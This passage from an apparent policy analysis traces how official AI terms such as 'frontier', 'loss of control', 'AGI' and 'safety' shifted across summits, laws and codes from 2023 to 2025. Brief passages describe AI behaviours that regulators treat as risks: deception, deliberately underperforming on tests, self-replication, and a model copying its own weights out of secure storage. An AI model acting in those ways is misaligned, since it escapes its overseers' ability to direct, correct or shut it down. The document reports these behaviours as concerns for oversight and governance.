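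This copying makes official language look more independent than it is. Someone who finds self-replication in an American document, a G7 code and a European law might think three governments had arrived at the same worry separately. Most of the wording comes from one list, passed along by officials who had reason to prefer words that other governments had already accepted. So although European legislators evidently found the phrase about models "training other models" acceptable, the recital is weak evidence that they had thought much about AI speeding up its own development.

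A recital also creates no duties, but courts and officials use it to interpret the articles. The definition of systemic risk in those articles refers to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but does not mention control. The EU's 2025 code of practice gave the recital's list more weight. The Act does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence".

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, in April 2021, had no rules on general-purpose models. In November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Slovenia was chairing the member states' negotiations and put the term "general purpose AI systems" into a draft. ChatGPT, the usual explanation for the Act's rules on these models, therefore can't explain where the term came from, though it probably explains why the rules became so much heavier. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on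 the law published a letter about the speed of recent progress and promised rules for very powerful AI, which is moderate evidence that ChatGPT had this effect.

### The scientists' choice of words

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, appeared in interim form on 17 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers, as did the EU and the UN. Its title used the term "advanced AI", but its text was about "general-purpose AI". When ministers in Seoul welcomed the report a few days later, they described its subject as the risks of "frontier AI".

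The scientists said they were concentrating on general-purpose AI because it had advanced especially fast in recent years. The term also suited the evidence they had to summarise, because much of the research on bias, fraud or privacy used models some way behind the best. A report confined to frontier models would have had to leave that research out.

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI explicitly distinguished "general-purpose AI" from AGI, because the two terms are easy to confuse. It used AGI in roughly the usual sense, for a possible future AI, and described general-purpose AI as a much weaker concept. This allowed the report to discuss the systems of 2024 without taking a position on whether AGI was coming. It reported that different experts thought capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

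The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI used "loss of control" as a heading and defined it as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly doing harm. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the abilities to bring this about, but they disagreed about future systems. Some considered such scenarios implausible, some likely, and others improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Because the report could include that disagreement, it didn't need a phrase like "issues of control".

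### The United Nations and "safe, secure and trustworthy"

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Its title includes the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". The resolution covers only non-military AI, and much of it is about helping poorer countries get access to the technology. It recognises that AI is developing quickly, but it doesn't single out frontier models or mention loss of control, AGI, superintelligence or AI that builds AI.

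The American drafters reused three adjectives from Biden's order of October 2023, which was on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. The G7 had used the same words that month. The EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, had favoured "trustworthy" since 2019. The phrase was broad enough for any government to vote for. In the resolution, it includes being human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and privacy-preserving.

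Governments used similar language in the Global Digital Compact, adopted at the UN on 22 September 2024. They acknowledged that the pace and power of new technologies were creating risks for humanity, some of them not yet fully known, and said that people should keep oversight of the technology. This was close to the Bletchley signatories' starting position. They also promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Like the resolution, the compact contains no list of dangerous behaviours. Most of the UN's 193 members have no company anywhere near the frontier, so unequal access to AI was bound to get more space than risks such as models copying themselves.

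### A memorandum for American security agencies

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It ordered the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, to seek access to at least two frontier models before their release and test them within 180 days. The tests were to measure how far a model could help with cyberattacks or speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious behaviour on its own or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

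The last instruction comes closer to automated AI research than anything else in the main governmental texts of 2024, but the phrase "such capabilities" narrows it. Read literally, it is about the spread of dangerous models, like the G7's line on "training other models", rather than faster progress. The distinction matters less in practice, because a tester would have to find out whether the model can do the work of an AI developer, and if it can, that bears on both the spread of dangerous models and the pace of progress.

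The American institute and its British counterpart had already begun such testing. They examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its abilities in software and AI development, before its release on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The timing is weak evidence that the memorandum was based on what testers were already doing or planning.

The memorandum also brought the British term into American security policy. It defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks and similar tests. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found this consistent with the administration's other recent moves, and quoted the institute's director as saying that it concentrated on advanced AI, especially frontier models.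 The word "near" makes the class slightly larger than "match or exceed" does. The memorandum kept the older term, "dual-use foundation model", for passages about public safety, so it uses separate terms for a model's capability and its potential danger.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) described the memorandum's premise as the expectation that advances at the frontier would matter for national security "in the near future". Officials' account of speed was more definite than Bletchley's "rapid and uncertain". They accepted that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but thought four forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating": better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data. They did not list AI's own contribution to research. The public text includes "system autonomy" among the risks for testers to assess, but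 does not use the terms "loss of control", "AGI" or "superintelligence". The wording of the classified annex is unknown.

Biden's 2023 order had required the memorandum, so no other event is needed to explain why it exists. It is also unusually explicit about spreading terms, directing the State Department to promote "internationally shared definitions" that are as consistent as possible with American policy, the G7 code and the UN resolution. This is strong evidence that, by October 2024 at least, the American government wanted phrases to be repeated from one text to another.

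### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI

Less than a month later, an American official body did use the word AGI. Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000, and congressional leaders appoint its twelve members. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation does not mention loss of control, testing or automated AI research.

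The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first standard is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI. The second, which requires beating the best mathematician at mathematics and the best strategist at strategy, describes what Bostrom called superintelligence. The commission therefore asked Congress to race for superintelligence, which it called AGI, possibly without noticing the difference. The drafting doesn't seem to have been careful, since the version in USCC's *Recommendations*, on the commission's website, uses "usurp" instead of "surpass".

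The commission wanted long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. These proposals look more like generous procurement than the original Manhattan Project, which was a secret military programme that built its own factories and had a well-defined product.

The recommendation has no legal force, and it doesn't show that the administration or Congress had accepted the advisory panel's view of AGI. But Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said that the commissioners had approved the whole report unanimously and voted ten of its 32 recommendations particularly important, including the call for an AGI programme. Two commissioners were still discussing the proposal with reporters the following February, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*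 (2025), which described the annual report as a roadmap for Congress.

Critics thought the commission's evidence was thin, and they had a point. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But to justify a crash programme, the commission would have had to show that China's government was pursuing AGI as a national project, that AGI was close enough to race for, and that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. It would also have had to explain why a government programme would do better than companies that were already spending tens of billions of dollars. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek did say they wanted to build AGI, but that didn't show that the Chinese government had a programme to build it.

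Translation is part of the difficulty. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the ruling party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The Politburo may have been endorsing AGI about a year and a half before the American commission did, or taking an interest in chatbots five months after ChatGPT's release. The phrase is too ambiguous to support an argument about a race.

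### Aschenbrenner's essays and the first reasoning models

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that was widely read in Washington. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He argued that many copies of such a system could then do AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. He expected the American government to take charge through something like the Manhattan Project, and he wanted the United States to beat China.

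The resemblance to the commission's proposal five months later is obvious, but it is weak evidence of influence. The recommendation doesn't name Aschenbrenner, and the Manhattan Project comparison was already in circulation. A Politico article had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023, and in July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Trump were drafting plans for "Manhattan Projects" in military AI. The recommendation also omits the step on which Aschenbrenner's argument most depends, from automated research to superintelligence, and doesn't clearly separate the two levels of ability that he distinguished. The commissioners may well have read him, or just have heard the idea from someone who had.

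OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported an average score of 74% for o1 and 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The release came too late to affect the Seoul summit, the AI Act or the UN resolution, and negotiators had all but finished the Global Digital Compact. The memorandum followed six weeks later, but it doesn't include time spent reasoning, the new feature of o1, among the four forces that its drafters thought were driving progress. The commission's recommendation doesn't mention o1. The only evidence that o1 influenced either American text is that it was released first.

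## February 2025: the Paris summit and the renaming of the safety institutes

OpenAI announced test results for o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* had been finished fifteen days earlier, so its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note at the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate" (Bengio, 2025).

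The report came out on 29 January 2025. As the title of the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* suggests, governments were supposed to use it at the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The statement that most of them signed there contains nothing about frontier models, loss of control or dangerous capabilities. (A second Paris text, of November 2026, is a separate document.)

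### What the scientists wrote

The 96 contributors, who included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, disagreed about how fast capabilities would advance. If the computation used for training kept growing at its recent rate, some models at the end of 2026 would use about 100 times as much as the largest model of 2023, and by 2030 about 10,000 times as much. The o3 results suggested that capabilities could also advance by letting a finished model use more computation on each problem. That is expensive, but in his note, Bengio cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released on 20 January, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down.

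Bengio also discussed automated AI research in the note. He wrote that the results underscored the need to understand how developers' growing use of AI "may affect the speed of further AI development itself", a need no summit declaration had stated.

The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a future situation in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A system could actively cause this only if it had capabilities that could undermine human control and used them. The report listed ten capabilities that might do so, including deception, persuasion, offensive hacking and "AI development", which means a system modifying itself or building more capable ones. Tests of o1 had found rudimentary versions of several, but experts agreed that no existing system could undermine human control.

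Bengio and his colleagues connected the risk of losing control of AI to the speed of progress. They thought AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. A government that expected moderate progress could therefore read the report and reasonably give loss of control low priority.

The scientists were cautious about the other terms. Their glossary describes "frontier AI" as a term "sometimes used" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. They kept AGI separate from general-purpose AI, as in the interim version, and the glossary has no entry for superintelligence.

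Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, signed a foreword to the report, which isn't itself a government text. They wrote that "our collective understanding of frontier AI systems has improved", and that nobody would adopt the technology without safety. So less than two weeks before the summit, a minister of the host country signed a text that used the vocabulary of Bletchley.

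### What the governments signed

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. By the first count, according to Business Standard, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories included China but not the United States or Britain. The statement, as posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with the "rapid development of AI technologies", which it calls "a major paradigm shift", and then discusses digital divides and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

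The signatories' priorities were access to AI, openness and trust, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. They welcomed a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory to track AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. They wrote that this was the first summit to discuss AI and energy with companies and civil society as well as governments.

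The safety passage has three sentences and about 70 of the text's roughly 800 words. In the first sentence, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In the third, they promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which usually means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. The single paragraph on frontier risks in the Bletchley declaration has about 180 words, and the ministers in Seoul wrote six numbered paragraphs under the heading "Safety".

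| Subject | Bletchley and Seoul | Paris, February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Bletchley: "rapid and uncertain rate of change" | "Rapid development", "a major paradigm shift" | Weakened: the uncertainty is gone |
| Frontier AI | Both: "frontier" models have particular risks | No mention | Dropped |
| Control | Bletchley: "unintended issues of control"; Seoul: "evade human oversight" | No mention | Dropped |
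| Severity | Bletchley: "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; Seoul: "severe risks" | Risks to "information integrity" | Weakened |
| Weapons and hacking | Bletchley: cybersecurity and biotechnology; Seoul: chemical and biological weapons | No mention | Dropped |
| Risk thresholds | Seoul: ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit | Signatories "note" voluntary commitments | Weakened |
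| Scientific report | Seoul: ministers looked forward to the final version | No mention; support for a UN scientific panel | Dropped |
| General standard | Seoul: "safe, secure and trustworthy" | The same words, with "ethical" and "human-centric" | Kept |
| Access | Bletchley: "bridging the digital divide" | "Bridge digital divides" | Kept, and moved to the opening paragraph |

The Paris statement also doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research, but earlier declarations had left them out too. It omits "issues of control" and "catastrophic" as well, although France, China, Australia and other countries that signed in Paris had accepted those terms at Bletchley. The host could have copied them, as the EU's legislators had. But at least 30 of the 58 countries had not been at Bletchley, and some of them might have objected.

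"Human control" did appear in another document that week, a French-led declaration on weapons that use AI, which more than twenty countries signed. There, the phrase referred to soldiers and commanders remaining responsible for the use of force, not to preventing general-purpose models from escaping supervision.

### Where the Paris wording came from

France had settled on "Action" by May 2024, when ministers in Seoul referred to the upcoming "AI Action Summit in France". This was before Donald Trump won the American election and before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can explain why the name omitted "Safety". South Korea had already left the word out of the title of its own summit.

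The summit's best-known speech, by the American vice president JD Vance, cannot have caused the wording either, because he spoke on 11 February, after EU member states had approved the text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to member states' ambassadors, is dated 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that member states finished approving the text on 6 February, after two extensions. The next day officials sent round the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version with "a minor update in the title".

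There is strong evidence that the French hosts' own aims shaped the statement. Its first paragraph invokes the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an initiative on development and climate finance that President Emmanuel Macron launched in 2023, and the statement's title echoes the pact's name. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the hosts called for AI that serves everyone, with "inclusive governance", while preserving "our sovereignty". According to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025), Macron told the summit that he wanted "just and open access" for the whole planet and no "subjugation".

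Moderate evidence suggests that worry about European competitiveness was a further motive. Macron's office, the Élysée, published a background paper on 7 February, before the summit, that described "an assertive European attractiveness strategy" and European companies that would become international AI champions (Élysée 2025, republished copy). French organisers hoped the meeting would bring investment to European AI, according to *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News 2025). On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. A host announcing such investment has a reason to keep talk of catastrophe out of the closing statement, though no official gave this as the reason for any particular omission.

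The evidence that R1 influenced the Paris statement is weak. DeepSeek had released the model openly, so anyone could download it, and the signatories wrote of solutions "focusing on open AI models". But French politicians had championed open models since at least 2023, when the French company Mistral released its first. R1's effect on the scientists' report is much better documented, since Bengio cited the model by name.

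The evidence that France softened the text for the new American government is also weak. If the drafters had been trying to please Trump's officials, the obvious words to remove before "frontier" would have been "inclusive", "sustainable" and "gender equality". They kept all three, and the United States didn't sign.

### Two refusals in opposite directions

Trump had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day in office. This ended the duty to report very large training runs and safety tests to the government, and "dual-use foundation model" was no longer a central term in American policy. Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, which made it policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from ideological bias. The new order uses none of the five terms that this report follows.

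The change of president caused the repeal of Biden's order. The evidence for this is strong, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Those objections did not depend on any view about how capable AI was or how fast it was advancing.

In Paris, Vance took the same line. He began by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and gave his subject as "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The AI future, he told the audience, would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator's transcript). He conceded that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted protection from competitors. He also urged Europeans to look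 to "this new frontier" with optimism. At Bletchley, "frontier" had singled out the most capable models as the most worrying, but Vance used it for all of AI and as an invitation.

Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign the statement and called content moderation "authoritarian censorship". The American government did not explain its objections in detail, so the speech is the best guide to them. It is good evidence that the government disliked international AI rules in general, but weaker evidence of which words in the statement it found unacceptable.

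Vance agreed with the hosts more than his tone suggested. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) points out that he endorsed Macron's emphasis on AI's opportunities. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, credits him with resetting the international debate. This overstates his role, since the French had moved the summit away from safety months before he took office. He disagreed with them mostly about regulation and who should set it.

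Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. By this account, Britain found the text too weak on risk, while the United States complained that people at such meetings worried too much about it. Readers would have missed this difference in news reports that only listed the two countries as refusing together.

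Not everyone believed the British explanation. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the refusal as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards growth unconstrained by regulation. The prime minister's spokesperson denied that Britain was copying Washington. The official explanation has some support, because Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, and the statement contains almost nothing about national security. But the government would have had reason to give the same explanation if it wanted to avoid annoying Trump.

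### The critics and the hosts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he wanted governments to deal with the security risks and economic disruption much faster. Bengio also said the summit had missed its chance. He acknowledged useful discussions about health and the environment but thought the benefits would arrive only if leaders faced the risks of frontier models. He said scientific evidence showed that these risks were closer than governments assumed.

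Both critics had a stake in the matter, though that doesn't make them wrong. Amodei's company sells the technology whose importance he was predicting, and Bengio had chaired the report that governments had ignored in their statement. The evidence supports Bengio on the narrower question of whether governments had used the report. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, was blunter in *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, telling his audience that the report was intended to inform the Paris discussions and "that didn't happen!"

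Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, criticised Britain's refusal to sign the statement, warning that it could undercut the country's credibility on safe AI.

Macron's advisers had answered such complaints before the summit opened by saying they wanted a meeting about more than safety. AI was already affecting jobs, electricity supplies and the distribution of economic power, and most countries had had little say in it. This is a fair argument for adding subjects but a weaker one for removing others, since the statement could have covered them in a couple more sentences. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) describes one result of the broader agenda, a coalition of 91 partners that included 37 technology companies and ten countries.

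### The institutes change their names

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle announced in Munich that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work "won't change".

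These claims are consistent only if the institute had never done much on bias. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start, which is mostly right, but its written remit had been wider. When ministers founded the institute in November 2023, they wanted it to minimise surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and they listed societal impacts and loss of control among the things it would evaluate. According to SC Media UK, it was also meant to do fundamental research on keeping people safe when progress was fast and unpredictable. The Munich announcement mentions neither surprise nor loss of control, and its examples are all of people misusing AI.

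Ten days later Kyle brought back the missing risk, loss of control, without using the phrase. His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), cited Bengio's report for the warning that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". He repeated this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, and told her that capabilities relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the past 18 months (Kyle, 2025). So the scientists' report did reach policy, through a British minister rather than the Paris statement.

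Computing wrongly expected the AI Security Institute to drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI with human intent. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase not limited to crime or national security.

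Kyle told Onwurah that the new name brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it. The evidence that the United States influenced the change is weak. Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech three days after Vance had attacked censorship, but he didn't cite the United States as a reason. The evidence that R1 influenced the name is also weak. About a month after DeepSeek released R1, Kyle instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and wrote that American companies had led the way in taking security seriously. DeepSeek is the obvious company for him to have had in mind, but that would explain the instruction better than the name.

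The American institute's director left in early February, and the official US delegation to Paris included none of the institute's staff. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and said that standards would no longer limit innovators.

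The centre kept its job of testing commercial models under voluntary agreements, but its priorities became "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control, which the scientists had described as a hypothetical future scenario, doesn't fit that adjective well, and Lutnick's announcement didn't mention it. He also gave the centre two tasks that were more competitive: assessing foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors, and representing American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. There is strong evidence that the change of administration caused the renaming, because Lutnick explained the new name by rejecting the old policy.

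The international network took longer to change its name. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate "to advance the science of AI safety". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By the end of 2025, its members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

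By then "Safety Institutes" no longer described the American and British members. France had also chosen another name for its institute, launched on 31 January 2025, the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. The French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so French officials didn't have to choose between them, as Kyle did. The network's new, narrower name also avoids that choice, because it describes a method and leaves open what the measurements are for. People who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity can still agree on how to run a test, and the members had already been testing AI agents together. They probably changed the name because the old one had become awkward, but that is an inference from the membership.

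### A retreat or a wider agenda?

The argument that Paris was a retreat rests on governments' earlier promises. At Bletchley they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, with more safety summits to come. In Seoul, ministers planned to bring proposals for risk thresholds to the summit in France, but the Paris signatories adopted none and didn't say what had happened to the plan.

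Companies did more than governments to keep the commitments they had made in Seoul. About a dozen had published the safety frameworks they promised there by the time of the Paris summit or shortly after. However, the companies set the thresholds in those frameworks themselves and decide whether a model has crossed one, although governments had intended to help set the thresholds.

The opposing view has support from governments that signed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) presented the new text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Twice as many countries signed it as had attended Bletchley, and it covered subjects that many of them cared about more. The larger number of signatories doesn't fully explain the omissions, but it gave the summit a claim to represent countries without a frontier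 laboratory.

Technical work continued, and its vocabulary became bolder. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which "advanced AI systems – such as AGI" come to operate outside human control. It calls for better ways of assessing both what systems can do to undermine control and how often they do it. The ministers in Seoul had drawn the same distinction between capability and propensity. Bengio's team published a second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February, again with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

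"Retreat" therefore describes the governments' joint text but not the research. Scientists could keep studying loss of control even if no communiqué mentioned it. But the plan for internationally agreed thresholds needed governments to keep working on it together, and the Paris statement did not assign that work to anyone.

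## March to December 2025: AGI and superintelligence in speeches, codes and bills

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, forecast AGI in an industrial strategy published on 9 April, two months after the Paris summit. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". It described AGI as matching human capabilities on complex and varied tasks, which is close to the usual research meaning. Unlike the signatories in Paris, the Commission didn't need other governments to agree to its wording.

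The forecast supported a request for money. The EU's best public AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors, and the Commission wanted up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each, backed by a €20 billion fund. Computers four times as large are easier to justify if the next models will be far better than current ones. The Commission did not give a date or source for the forecast.

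### Von der Leyen's "next year"

Six weeks later, on 20 May, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave a date in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She didn't use the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", or discuss frontier models, control or automated AI research.

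She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90% of the current one in advance. She wanted the next one to allow faster responses to surprises, including storms and floods as well as new technology, so her argument would hold even if her date were wrong by a decade.

Her comparison is misleading because part of the apparent 24-year acceleration comes from comparing two different levels of ability. Surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022 gave median dates of about 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so 2050 was a reasonable forecast for that level. But "approach human reasoning" is a much lower standard, and so vague that nobody could easily show she was wrong.

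Others then repeated von der Leyen's remark in stronger terms. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported a claim that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and an Italian translation made the same change. Combs (2025) was headlined *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, though she hadn't mentioned superintelligence.

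The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the remark. About three months later, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

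On 10 November the council published a letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement. More than 200 academics had signed by 14 November. The letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), attributes her claim to Amodei, Huang and Altman and calls their predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". It doesn't mention Bengio, who wasn't selling models or chips. This omission weakens the letter, but naming Bengio doesn't justify the forecast, because the January scientific report he chaired gave no such date.

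The Commission's answer is strong evidence that predictions by company heads influenced the speech. But officials produced it months later, so it may not reliably show what von der Leyen's speechwriters read. RTÉ reported that the council also complained to the European Ombudsman that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the document. Someone may have been looking for sources after the speech.

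The Commission didn't retract the remark but did narrow it. A spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That position is defensible, but considerably weaker than "we expect this to happen already next year".

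Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two signatories of the letter or its surrounding campaign, objected to the April plan as well in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They argued that speculation about AGI encouraged governments to build data centres that used a lot of public money, electricity and water. Their criticism applies better to the plan than to the speech, because a flexible budget is useful whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, while a gigafactory could be a costly mistake if the expected leap doesn't come.

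### The EU code of practice

In July the Commission published a more careful document, a code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expected frontier developers to test their models. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

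The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The negotiators at Bletchley had accepted only "unintended issues of control".

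The code also treats an AI model as something that might work against its owner. Its definition of "insider threats" covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and it counts a model deliberately doing badly on a test as deception. A company must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that a model has copied its own weights, or parameters, out of secure storage. The same deadline applies to a theft by hackers.

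Automated AI research appears in two places. An appendix lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of risk, next to the ability to self-replicate and self-improve. The definition of loss of control mentions models "autonomously creating or improving" other AI systems. This wording is much clearer than the G7's reference to "training other models".

But the final code doesn't include automated research among its four main risks. The first draft, published in November 2024, did, on the grounds that it could greatly increase the pace of AI development. Under the final code, a company has to consider automated research as a possible route to some other harm, such as loss of control, but doesn't have to treat faster progress as a risk in itself. The code describes some risks as having "high velocity", meaning that the harm could arrive quickly, not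 that AI is improving quickly.

The code's glossary and its lists of risks and capabilities don't mention AGI or superintelligence. A tester can try to find out whether a model automates research, but the code would have had to define AGI before anyone could test for it.

The AI Act required a code, so no event in 2025 is needed to explain why it was written. The code's appendix cites recital 110 of the Act and "international approaches", which is strong evidence that earlier official texts helped shape its list. Scientists also helped draft the code, including Bengio, who chaired one of the expert groups.

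### A race without AGI

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and its stated aim is global dominance in AI. In 2024 an American advisory commission wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI, but the Action Plan doesn't define winning as reaching AGI or any other level of ability. It doesn't mention superintelligence or automated AI research either.

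The plan does use "frontier" in roughly the Bletchley sense. Officials wrote that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks from cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and they wanted the government to test frontier models for these risks. They also wrote that such models' behaviour was hard to predict because their workings were poorly understood, which is almost the same reasoning as in the Bletchley declaration.

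The phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear in the plan, but the plan calls for research on "AI control", meaning methods for keeping a system in check even if it behaves badly. The officials justified this research mainly by the needs of soldiers and spies, who can't rely on an unpredictable tool. They could therefore support some of the same research as people who worried about AI escaping human control, without sharing that worry.

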